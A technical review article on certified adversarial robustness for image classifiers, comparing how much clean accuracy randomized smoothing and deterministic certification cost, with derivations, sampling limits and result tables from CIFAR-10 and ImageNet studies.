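# Accuracy cost of randomized smoothing compared with deterministic certification

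## Two kinds of robustness certificate

Randomized smoothing and deterministic certification are two ways to prove that an image classifier will keep its answer when someone alters the image slightly. Classifiers certified either way tend to mislabel more ordinary images than those trained without regard for robustness. Randomized smoothing lowers accuracy because the network has to classify many copies of each image with heavy noise added. Deterministic certification lowers it by restricting or regularizing the network until its outputs are simple enough to bound, which leaves the network less freedom to fit the data.

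### Perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a network return a wrong label. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. The attacker chooses a loss function that is large when the network is wrong, and computes how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel. The attacker then moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back if it is beyond the permitted distance from the original, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. Large commercial systems are still vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled production models from four companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude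 Opus 4.6, with techniques more than a decade old.

The "permitted distance" has two standard definitions. Here, pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the perturbation δ is a list of d changes, one for each pixel value. The input dimension d is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, and 150,528 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, at the usual image size of 224 by 224. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. All the images within a given distance of the original form a ball around it with that distance as its radius.

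An ℓ2 budget limits the overall change to an image, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that, on a scale from 0 to 255, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand pixels by 8. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by 8 at once.

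Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly with a proof that no perturbation of size up to r changes the label. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are labeled correctly and robust at that radius, because the proof method may be too weak to certify some robust inputs. Testing with attacks gives an upper bound, because it counts a correctly labeled input as robust whenever the attack fails, even if a better attack would have succeeded.

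### Why attacks alone cannot settle the matter

In practice, the failure of one attack on a defence has been weak evidence that no attack can succeed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without certificates from ICLR 2018. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that they spoiled the gradient an attacker follows without removing the adversarial examples. Some, for instance, passed the image through a clean-up step that has no usable derivative. The researchers ran the image through that step as normal but treated the step as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. With this and similar techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated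 gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.031.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the defence in question. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such tests, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from leading conferences, without needing new attack techniques. The original tests had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The pattern has continued. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack, a standard automated set of attacks, succeeded at most 52% of the time against a newer defence on CIFAR-100, while an attack adapted to that defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

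Athalye and colleagues explain this record by pointing out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender must show that no method does. Only a proof can show this, and such a proof for a particular image and radius is called a certificate.

### Deterministic certificates

A deterministic certificate is a proof computed from the network, with no sampling and no probability of failure. Given an image and a radius, the method calculates how far each of the network's output scores could move if the input moved anywhere within that radius. If the chosen label's score always stays the highest, no perturbation within the radius can change the label.

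Exact methods, which determine whether a label-changing perturbation exists, rely on general-purpose logic and optimization solvers. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that none had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Practical methods are therefore conservative. Their bounds may be too wide but never too narrow, so they sometimes fail to certify an image that is safe. One family, bound propagation, passes the whole set of possible inputs through the network and computes, at each layer, a set that contains every value that could occur. Another uses Lipschitz networks, which are designed so that their outputs cannot change by more than a known multiple of the change in the input. A large enough gap between the top score and the rest then yields a certified radius.

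The difficulty for both families is that small overestimates at each layer compound with depth. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) observe in *LipNeXt* that multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of ordinary layers can give an overall bound so loose that the certified radius is tiny. Researchers therefore choose the architecture or training objective to keep the bound tight, but this reduces accuracy because a network that is easy to bound often fits the data less well.

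For some years this limited deterministic methods to smaller images. The survey *SoK* (2020) found that only smoothing could reach ImageNet scale at the time. Hu and colleagues have since trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters and certified them on ImageNet, so the two kinds of certificate can now be compared there as well as on CIFAR-10.

### Smoothing certificates

Randomized smoothing requires no knowledge of the network's internals. It starts with an ordinary network, the base classifier, and adds Gaussian noise to each pixel value of the image before each query. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is called the noise level. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often under this noise. The probability of that label is the top-class probability, p_A.

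A base classifier that gives the same label for nearly all noisy copies of an image should not be easy to push over to another label, because a small perturbation barely alters the distribution of the noisy copies. Lecuyer and colleagues first turned this intuition into a guarantee, and Li and colleagues strengthened it, but both guarantees understated the true robustness. Cohen and colleagues found the exact expression. In its two-class form, their theorem covers a base classifier that returns label A with probability p_A greater than one half under noise centred on the image x. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

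R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a share p_A of any normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations above its mean. The formula also holds for more than two classes as long as p_A exceeds one half, because one can treat all the other labels as the second class.

The proof uses one fact about the base classifier, the value of p_A. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud in the space of images, and p_A is the share of that cloud inside the region where the base classifier answers A. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud to x + δ without changing its shape. The proof then has to find the smallest share of the shifted cloud that the region could hold.

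The worst region can be found from the ratio of the shifted cloud's density to the original cloud's density at each point z. For two Gaussians of equal spread, this ratio is exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²), which depends only on how far z lies along δ. The worst region holds a share p_A of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one, so it consists of the points with the lowest ratios, which are the furthest back along δ. These points form a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Choosing the points with the lowest ratios is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

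Along the direction of δ, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so the half-space contains a share p_A of the noisy inputs around x when its boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The perturbation reduces that distance by ‖δ‖, so in the worst case label A has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is about 0.64, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. At worst, a perturbation of length 0.3 could lower the probability of the correct label from 90% to about 75%, and one of length 0.64 could lower it to 50%. On CIFAR-10, the noise vector typically has length σ√d, or about 28, which is more than forty times the certified radius. A higher σ would give a larger radius for the same p_A, but more noise also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers p_A.

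Cohen and colleagues showed that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A whose smoothed version changes its answer. For a linear classifier, R is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, R can understate the true robustness. The same paper constructs a classifier whose smoothed version never changes its answer, although the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

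### Sampling and the probability of error

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so it has to be estimated by counting votes. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues draws 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then 100,000 fresh copies to estimate how often that label comes up. It uses the second count to calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A and puts that bound into the formula. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains, returning no label because the votes do not determine one with the required confidence. In the example above, 90,000 votes out of 100,000 would give a bound of about 0.897 and a radius of about 0.63, so sampling reduces the radius only slightly.

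Estimating the vote from a finite sample reduces the certified radius more when the base classifier is nearly unanimous. Even if all 100,000 sampled votes agree, a small share of dissent remains possible, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, according to *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Collecting the votes is also slow. Certification took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image, and they certified only 500 ImageNet images.

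A smoothing certificate holds only with high probability. Each certificate usually has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, which means at most ten false certificates on average over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues argue that even this rate rules out smoothing where a guarantee must be absolute. The rate hardly affects accuracy comparisons, because a tenth of a percentage point is small and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy changed little when they varied the permitted error rate.

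Abstention directly lowers the clean accuracy of randomized smoothing, because an abstention on an ordinary image counts as a mistake. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues, which returns a label without a radius, abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Part of the clean accuracy lost to smoothing therefore depends on how much computation is available. An attacker can also cause abstentions by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. Deterministic methods lose no accuracy to abstention and, as Sun and colleagues note, add no computation when the classifier is in use.

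### Converting between the norms

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 balls, while much of the work on bound propagation concerns ℓ∞ balls. To compare them one needs a conversion. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the sum of the squared changes is at most dε², so the ℓ2 norm is at most ε√d. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε therefore fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d, and a certificate for the larger ball covers the smaller one. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used this conversion to obtain ℓ∞ certificates from smoothed classifiers. The ℓ2 radius that it requires grows with the size of the image:

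| Dataset | Input dimension d | √d | ℓ2 radius for ε = 2/255 | ℓ2 radius for ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.43 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet (224 by 224) | 150,528 | 388.0 | 3.0 | 12.2 |

Covering a change of two levels in every pixel value requires an ℓ2 radius seven times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, certifying a radius of 12.2 would require noise with a standard deviation σ above 3, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

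Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 also gives a small radius. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is never smaller than its ℓ∞ norm, so an ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε covers the ℓ2 ball of radius ε. At ε = 2/255, that radius is less than 0.01. Each method looks weak in the other's norm, so a fair comparison has to state which norm it uses.

A comparison of clean accuracy also has to hold the certified radius fixed, since almost any method can recover clean accuracy by proving less. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as having so far achieved better certified accuracy than verification, and as scaling to larger datasets and models. That claim concerns how much each method can prove. It leaves open which method loses more accuracy on ordinary images at the same radius, and why.

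## How clean accuracy falls as the noise level rises

Raising the noise level σ, the main setting of a smoothed classifier, lowers its clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured this drop on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2019, and researchers still used the ImageNet networks from that study as a baseline in 2026.

### The 2019 measurements

The base classifier was a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and the 50-layer ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each σ, Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network on images with noise of that level and then smoothed it with the same noise. They certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images, with 100,000 noisy copies of each. On CIFAR-10 they obtained these certified accuracies, in percent, at each ℓ2 radius:

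| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

On ImageNet the radii go up to 3.0:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
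| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The column for radius 0 gives the clean accuracy, apart from a small difference caused by the certification rule. Accuracy in this column falls by 36 points on CIFAR-10 between the lowest and highest σ, and by 23 points on ImageNet over a narrower range of σ. The ImageNet figures are less precise because a sample of 500 images has a standard error of about two points.

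Even the lightest noise reduces clean accuracy. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues tested the networks that Cohen's group had trained without noise. The networks' accuracy on clean images was 91% in the median CIFAR-10 class and 78% in the median ImageNet class.

Mohapatra and colleagues also trained and smoothed their own CIFAR-10 classifiers with noise levels up to 3.0. They reported the mean certified radius twice, once over the correctly labelled images and once over all images, counting each mistake as a radius of zero. Dividing the second mean by the first gives the clean accuracy, shown in the fourth column below. The last two columns give each classifier's accuracy on its worst and best classes.

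| σ | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images | Implied clean accuracy (%) | Lowest class (%) | Highest class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 82 | 68 | 93 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 75 | 55 | 89 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 64 | 42 | 82 |
| 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 47 | 21 | 73 |
| 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 35 | 10 | 61 |
| 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.38 | 27 | 5 | 53 |
| 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.32 | 18 | 1 | 41 |

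Up to σ = 1.0, the implied accuracies agree with the 2019 figures to within about two points. At σ = 3.0, the classifier is right 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The mean radius over all images peaks at about 0.5 and then declines, so beyond σ = 1.0, adding noise reduces the radius more through misclassified images than it increases it on images still classified correctly.

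### How voting changes the decision regions

A smoothed classifier loses accuracy for four reasons. The base classifier makes mistakes on noisy images, the vote shrinks small or narrow regions of the input space, training with noise makes the network fit the data less closely, and the procedure abstains when the vote is close. Two simple classifiers isolate the effect of the vote.

When a base classifier has two classes and a flat boundary between them, more than half of the symmetric noise around any clean input falls on the input's side of the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier therefore agrees with the base classifier everywhere, whatever the value of σ. Only sampling can lower accuracy in this case. With 100,000 noisy copies, the procedure abstains when the leading label gets less than about 50.5% of the vote, which happens only within about 0.012σ of the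 boundary.

The other classifier takes a single number as input and assigns one class to the interval from −t to t and a second class to everything outside it. An input at the centre of the interval has the best chance of keeping its label, and the share of its noisy copies that stay inside is 2Φ(t/σ) − 1. When t is less than about 0.67σ, that share is below one half, so the smoothed classifier assigns the outer class to every input, even though the base classifier labels every clean input correctly.

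As σ increases, the interval shrinks slowly at first and then rapidly. The smoothed classifier keeps about 93% of the interval's width at σ = t, 74% at σ = 1.25t, 48% at σ = 1.4t, and none above 1.48t. A modest increase in noise can therefore eliminate a class whose interval was almost intact.

In high dimensions, a region bounded on every side is even more fragile. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, noisy copies lie at a distance of about σ√d, or 14, from the clean image. If a class occupied a ball of radius 10 around its images, nearly all the noisy copies would land outside it and the class would lose almost every vote, even though 10 is far larger than any certified radius in the tables. Smoothing works on real images only because the base classifier assigns the right label across enormous regions that contain almost only noisy images.

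Mohapatra and colleagues proved that bounded regions shrink as σ rises, and extended the analysis to regions bounded on only some sides. The space one class loses goes to other classes. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) say that bounded or convex regions generally contract while the regions around them expand. This should hurt some classes much more than others, and the last table shows such a gap between the best and worst class, of about 26 points at σ = 0.12 and 52 points at σ = 1.0. Cats were the worst class at both levels.

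The widening gap fits the theory but does not prove it. Cats may be harder than ships to recognise through noise. If so, the base classifier's mistakes would produce the same gap even without the vote. The network trained without noise already had an 18-point gap on clean images.

### Mistakes on noisy images and the cost of training against them

The largest potential loss comes from the base classifier's mistakes. A network trained only on clean photographs can't be expected to handle heavily noisy ones well, because the two hardly overlap in the input space. In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) call this an out-of-distribution problem that the certification method itself creates.

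Mohapatra and colleagues measured how much accuracy networks trained without noise lose when smoothed. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, accuracy was zero in at least eight of the ten classes and 72% in the best class, so overall accuracy was at most about 14%. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 98% in the best class and zero in at least eight others, which suggests the network was giving nearly every noisy image the same label. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, accuracy in the median class fell from 78% to 10%.

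Training on noisy images recovers most of this lost accuracy. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, it raises clean accuracy from at most 14% to 77%, which is still roughly 13 points below a network with no noise. The remaining loss comes from the base classifier's residual mistakes, the shrinking of decision regions and the side effects of training with noise. These losses interact because a network trained with noise learns different decision regions from one trained without it, so subtracting one accuracy from another does not measure each loss separately.

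The certified radii show, however, that the trained network still misclassifies many noisy copies of the images. At σ = 0.5, an image has a certified radius of 0.5 only if the correct label wins at least 84% of the vote. In the CIFAR-10 table, 66% of images are correct at that noise level but only 43% reach that radius, so about a third of the correctly labelled images win with less than 84%. Other images presumably fall just short of a majority and count as errors.

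Training with noise can also lower accuracy in itself. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) studies this effect with an idealised classifier. Each training image spreads its label over the surrounding space according to the density of the noise, and every point takes the label with the greatest total density. When σ is small, each training image contributes more density at its own location than all the others combined, so the classifier can reproduce any labelling of the training images. Above a threshold that depends on the training images and the shape of the noise, some labellings become impossible to reproduce. For example, if one image has a different label from all the rest, their combined density can exceed its own even at its own location, and the classifier then mislabels it.

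The theorem establishes that some labellings become impossible, but the true labelling of a set of photographs need not be among them, since similar pictures usually have the same label. To test the mechanism, Gao and colleagues gave random labels to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and trained networks on it at several noise levels, with 30 trials at each. The networks memorised every random label without noise, but their training accuracy fell steadily as σ rose. This confirms that noise makes arbitrary labels harder to fit, but it does not show how much accuracy falls on real labels.

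In tests with real labels on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs, clean accuracy fell as the noise level rose, while the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed. This suggests that the networks were failing to fit the training data, since overfitting would have widened the gap.

Pal and Sulam studied when training with noise helps a smoothed classifier. They considered two classes and assumed that training finds the ideal classifier for the data it receives. If the separate regions of a class are far apart, noisy training shrinks each region and smoothing shrinks it again, so training without noise gives better clean accuracy. If the regions are close together, each one affects the vote in its neighbours, and training with noise can improve the result. The effect of noisy training therefore depends on the distance between regions, which they call the interference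 distance. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that real images have regions close enough for noisy training to help. They also found that using different noise levels for training and smoothing can work better than the usual practice of using the same level for both.

### Abstention, and the difference between predicting and certifying

Abstention lowers accuracy by less than the abstention rate. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues labelled 65% of images correctly with 100 noisy copies of each, 68% with 1,000 and 69% with 10,000. Over the same range, the abstention rate fell by 11 percentage points, while correct labels rose by four points and wrong labels by seven. Most of the close votes that lead to abstention occur on images that the smoothed classifier would mislabel.

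Certification is stricter than prediction. To return a prediction, the procedure only has to establish that the leading label beats the runner-up, and with 1,000 classes a label can lead with 40% of the vote. A certificate requires more than half. An image whose correct label leads with 40% therefore counts as correct for prediction but as a failure in the radius 0 column, so that column understates accuracy for users who want labels without certificates. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 the difference is small, with 67% in the radius 0 column and 69% for prediction.

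Smoothing abstains more often when there is more noise or there are fewer samples. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports a test of the 2019 ResNet-50 on 2,048 ImageNet images, with σ = 0.5 and 2,000 noisy copies of each image. The smoothing procedure certified a label at radius 0 for 78.8% of the images, and its label was correct for 60.0% of all images. It declined to certify the other 21% or so. A prediction rule would have returned a label for many of those, and some of the labels would have been correct.

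### Why large radii require high noise

In several places in the tables, certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, for instance, it is 29% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at 2.0. This happens because a sample of 100,000 votes cannot certify a radius larger than about 3.8σ.

To derive the limit, suppose that all n noisy copies receive the same label. If the true top-class probability were p, a unanimous vote would have probability pⁿ. The lower confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability equals the permitted failure probability α, so the bound is α^(1/n). Substituting it into the formula for the certified radius gives the largest radius that the procedure can ever certify:

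R_max = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound on p is 0.99993, which gives the factor of 3.8. The limit is therefore 0.46 for σ = 0.12, 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.9 for σ = 0.5 and 3.8 for σ = 1.0. These limits explain every sudden drop in the tables.

Using more noisy copies of each image raises the largest certifiable radius very slowly. Reaching 4σ takes about 220,000 copies, and reaching 5σ takes about 24 million. At the speed of the 2019 experiments, 24 million copies would take an hour for each CIFAR-10 image. A radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25 is eight times the noise level and would need more than 10¹⁶ copies. In practice, a radius of 2.0 requires a σ above 0.5. The only networks in the tables that meet this requirement use σ = 1.0, and their clean accuracy is 47% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on ImageNet.

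Drawing unlimited noisy copies of each image would reduce the problem but not remove it. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, only 25% of images have a certified radius of 0.75 or more, so at most 25% could reach 1.0 with any number of copies. For an image to reach 1.0, the base classifier would have to classify all but about three in 100,000 of that image's noisy copies correctly.

Súkeník and colleagues call the sudden drops "certified accuracy waterfalls" and point out that they give users a reason to choose a larger σ, while a smaller σ better preserves clean accuracy and limits the shrinking of regions. Any single σ is a compromise between images that could tolerate more noise and images that need less, so some researchers vary the noise with the input.

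### Curves that combine several classifiers

Papers on smoothing often report the highest certified accuracy at each radius, choosing the best σ for each. Reported this way, the 2019 results on CIFAR-10 would be 83% at radius 0, 61% at 0.25, 43% at 0.5, 22% at 1.0 and 14% at 1.5. No single classifier achieves all five figures. The one with 83% clean accuracy certifies no images at radius 0.5, and the one that certifies 14% of images at radius 1.5 has a clean accuracy of 47%.

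Such a curve can hide large differences in clean accuracy. At a radius of 1.0, the CIFAR-10 classifiers with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 both certify 22% of images, but the first labels 66% of ordinary images correctly and the second only 47%. A user who needed only that radius would lose 19 points of clean accuracy by choosing σ = 1.0.

The summary table in Cohen and colleagues' paper lists the clean accuracy next to each certified accuracy, but one row has a misprint. It gives σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57% for the ImageNet classifier that certifies 19% of images at a radius of 2.0. The full results in the appendix show that this classifier has σ = 1.0 and a clean accuracy of 44%. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 2.0 cannot be certified because of the sampling limit.

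### Cheaper certificates

Several papers from 2026 try to avoid the thousands of noisy copies that each certificate requires. Two of them estimate the result of the vote over these copies instead of running it. This can save computation, but the noise still hides detail from the base classifier, so these methods don't recover the clean accuracy that ordinary smoothing loses, and they usually lose a little more.

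In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict how the votes would divide from the clean image alone. They compare its predictions with real votes on held-out images to calculate a safety margin. Subtracting this margin from the predicted top-class probability gives a value that should be below the true probability, and the usual formula converts that value into a radius.

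Certified accuracy at radius 0 fell by 0.19 to 0.84 points compared with a vote of 10,000 copies. On CIFAR-10, it went from 70.9% to 70.3%. The savings offset the work of preparing the second network after about 50,000 to 100,000 images. The small accuracy losses come with a much weaker guarantee than in the 2019 experiments, since the main comparison allowed both methods a failure probability of 25%, compared with 0.1% in 2019. The safety margin also limits the radius. A margin of 0.05, for instance, would keep it below 1.64σ even if the second network were completely certain. The guarantee also depends on future images resembling the held-out ones, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the inputs may require a new calibration.

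The method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* adds noise to the image once and approves the label if the network's top score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and limit how often the quick test approves an image that the full certificate rejects. The guarantee covers the average over future images: at most 5% of them should pass the test when a perturbation has changed their label. It promises nothing about any particular image. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and σ = 0.5, the quick test reduced certified accuracy as follows:

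| ℓ2 radius | Full smoothing (%) | Quick test (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 56.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.14 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.25 | 53.6 | 41.7 | 11.9 |
| 0.5 | 47.6 | 28.0 | 19.6 |

The loss grows with the radius because the 5% limit has to hold after the worst possible perturbation. The half-space argument that gives the certified radius also gives the limit for unperturbed images, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 0.4% at 0.5. At 0.75 it is below 0.1%, which is too low to verify with 500 images, so the quick test certifies nothing. Drawing up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image made it possible to certify a radius of 0.75 for a different classifier, a vision transformer with a denoiser in front of it.

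Certification takes one pass through the network and choosing the label takes a vote over 50 noisy copies of the image, so the total is 51 passes instead of 2,000. Users who cannot accept the lower certified accuracy can run the full vote whenever the quick test rejects an image. At a radius of 0.14, this averages 829 passes and certifies about as many images as full smoothing, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

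*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a gain in certified accuracy, whereas losses were reported for the other two methods. Its method uses a linear approximation of the network near each image to calculate the effect of the noise, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. The gain is very large for perturbations measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the method certifies 76.1% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, against 29.2% for the best sampling method in the comparison, and 84.3% against 69.8% at a radius of 0.5. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 points at such a small radius, since large samples estimate the vote closely. The difference more likely comes from the base classifier or the linear approximation, and any error in the approximation would directly affect the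 certified radius.

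## Recovering accuracy through training and input-dependent noise

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images with an ordinary loss, which penalises the network for each noisy copy it gets wrong. The certificate depends on the share of noisy copies that the network labels correctly, so several groups have designed training methods that target this share directly. Others vary σ between images, so that only images that can tolerate heavy noise receive it.

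### Training the base classifier for the vote

Salman and colleagues applied adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Their method, SmoothAdv, searches within a fixed ℓ2 distance of each training image x for the image x′ on which the network does worst on average under noise, then trains the network on noisy copies of x′. The search maximises −log E[F(x′ + noise)], where F(z) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label at z and E is the average over the noise, estimated from at most eight copies during training. Cohen and colleagues had earlier tried an attack with the logarithm inside the average and found it ineffective. That attack searches for an image that fools the base classifier despite the noise, whereas SmoothAdv targets the average prediction, which is much closer to the vote that decides the smoothed classifier's output.

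SmoothAdv trains a base classifier to have a higher p_A, and the standard procedure then certifies the smoothed classifier. With the best σ for each radius, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably weaker certificates.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, train without adversarial attacks. An image can fail certification at a target radius because the smoothed classifier mislabels it, or because the label is right but the certified radius is too short. Their loss combines the usual classification loss, for the first case, with a penalty for the second that grows with the shortfall in radius. A count of votes has no usable gradient, so during training they replace it with the average of the network's output probabilities. On ImageNet, this took 39% less time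 than adversarial training.

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, add a penalty to ordinary noisy training:

λ E[KL(f̄(x) ‖ f(x + δ))] + η H(f̄(x)).

Here δ is the noise, f(x + δ) is the list of class probabilities for one noisy copy of the input x, and f̄(x) is the average of these lists over the noise. The KL divergence measures how far the prediction for one copy is from the average, and the entropy H is large when the average is spread over several classes. The first term trains the classifier to give similar predictions for all copies, and the second trains it to concentrate those predictions on a single label. The weights λ and η set the balance between accuracy and robustness.

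Sun and colleagues compared these methods with plain noisy training, usually called Gaussian training, on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracies are in percent:

| σ | Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 81.3 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 78.7 | 55.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 75.8 | 57.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
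| 0.50 | Gaussian | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 0 |
| 0.50 | MACER | 64.7 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Consistency | 64.1 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Gaussian | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 43.7 | 36.9 | 30.5 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| 1.00 | MACER | 39.5 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 23.8 | 18.6 |
| 1.00 | Consistency | 45.7 | 37.8 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 16.6 |

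The Gaussian rows are three to five points above the 2019 figures at radius 0, probably because this version trains on four noisy copies of each image at a time.

At a fixed σ, all three methods lower clean accuracy by 2.6 to 12 points. The losses are smaller on ImageNet, where clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 fell from 57.2% with Gaussian training to 53.6% with SmoothAdv and 55.0% with consistency regularization.

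A network trained for the majority vote can often certify a given radius with less noise, which improves clean accuracy. At a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, the best Gaussian-trained classifier in the table uses σ = 1.0, certifies 13.1% of images and has a clean accuracy of 51.5%. Consistency regularization at σ = 0.5 certifies 22.6% and has a clean accuracy of 64.1%. For small radii, Gaussian training with light noise still gives the best clean accuracy.

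### Why the average certified radius favours easy images

Much of this literature measures progress by the average certified radius, which is the mean over all test images with each mistake counted as zero. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten proposed a customised model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average certified radius alone and did not have better certified accuracy at every radius.

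The problem comes from the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is nearly flat for uncertain images and very steep near certainty. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from zero to 0.76. An image contributes nothing while its p_A is below one half, even if p_A improves slightly. A method can therefore raise the average by making the network slightly more certain about images it already handles well.

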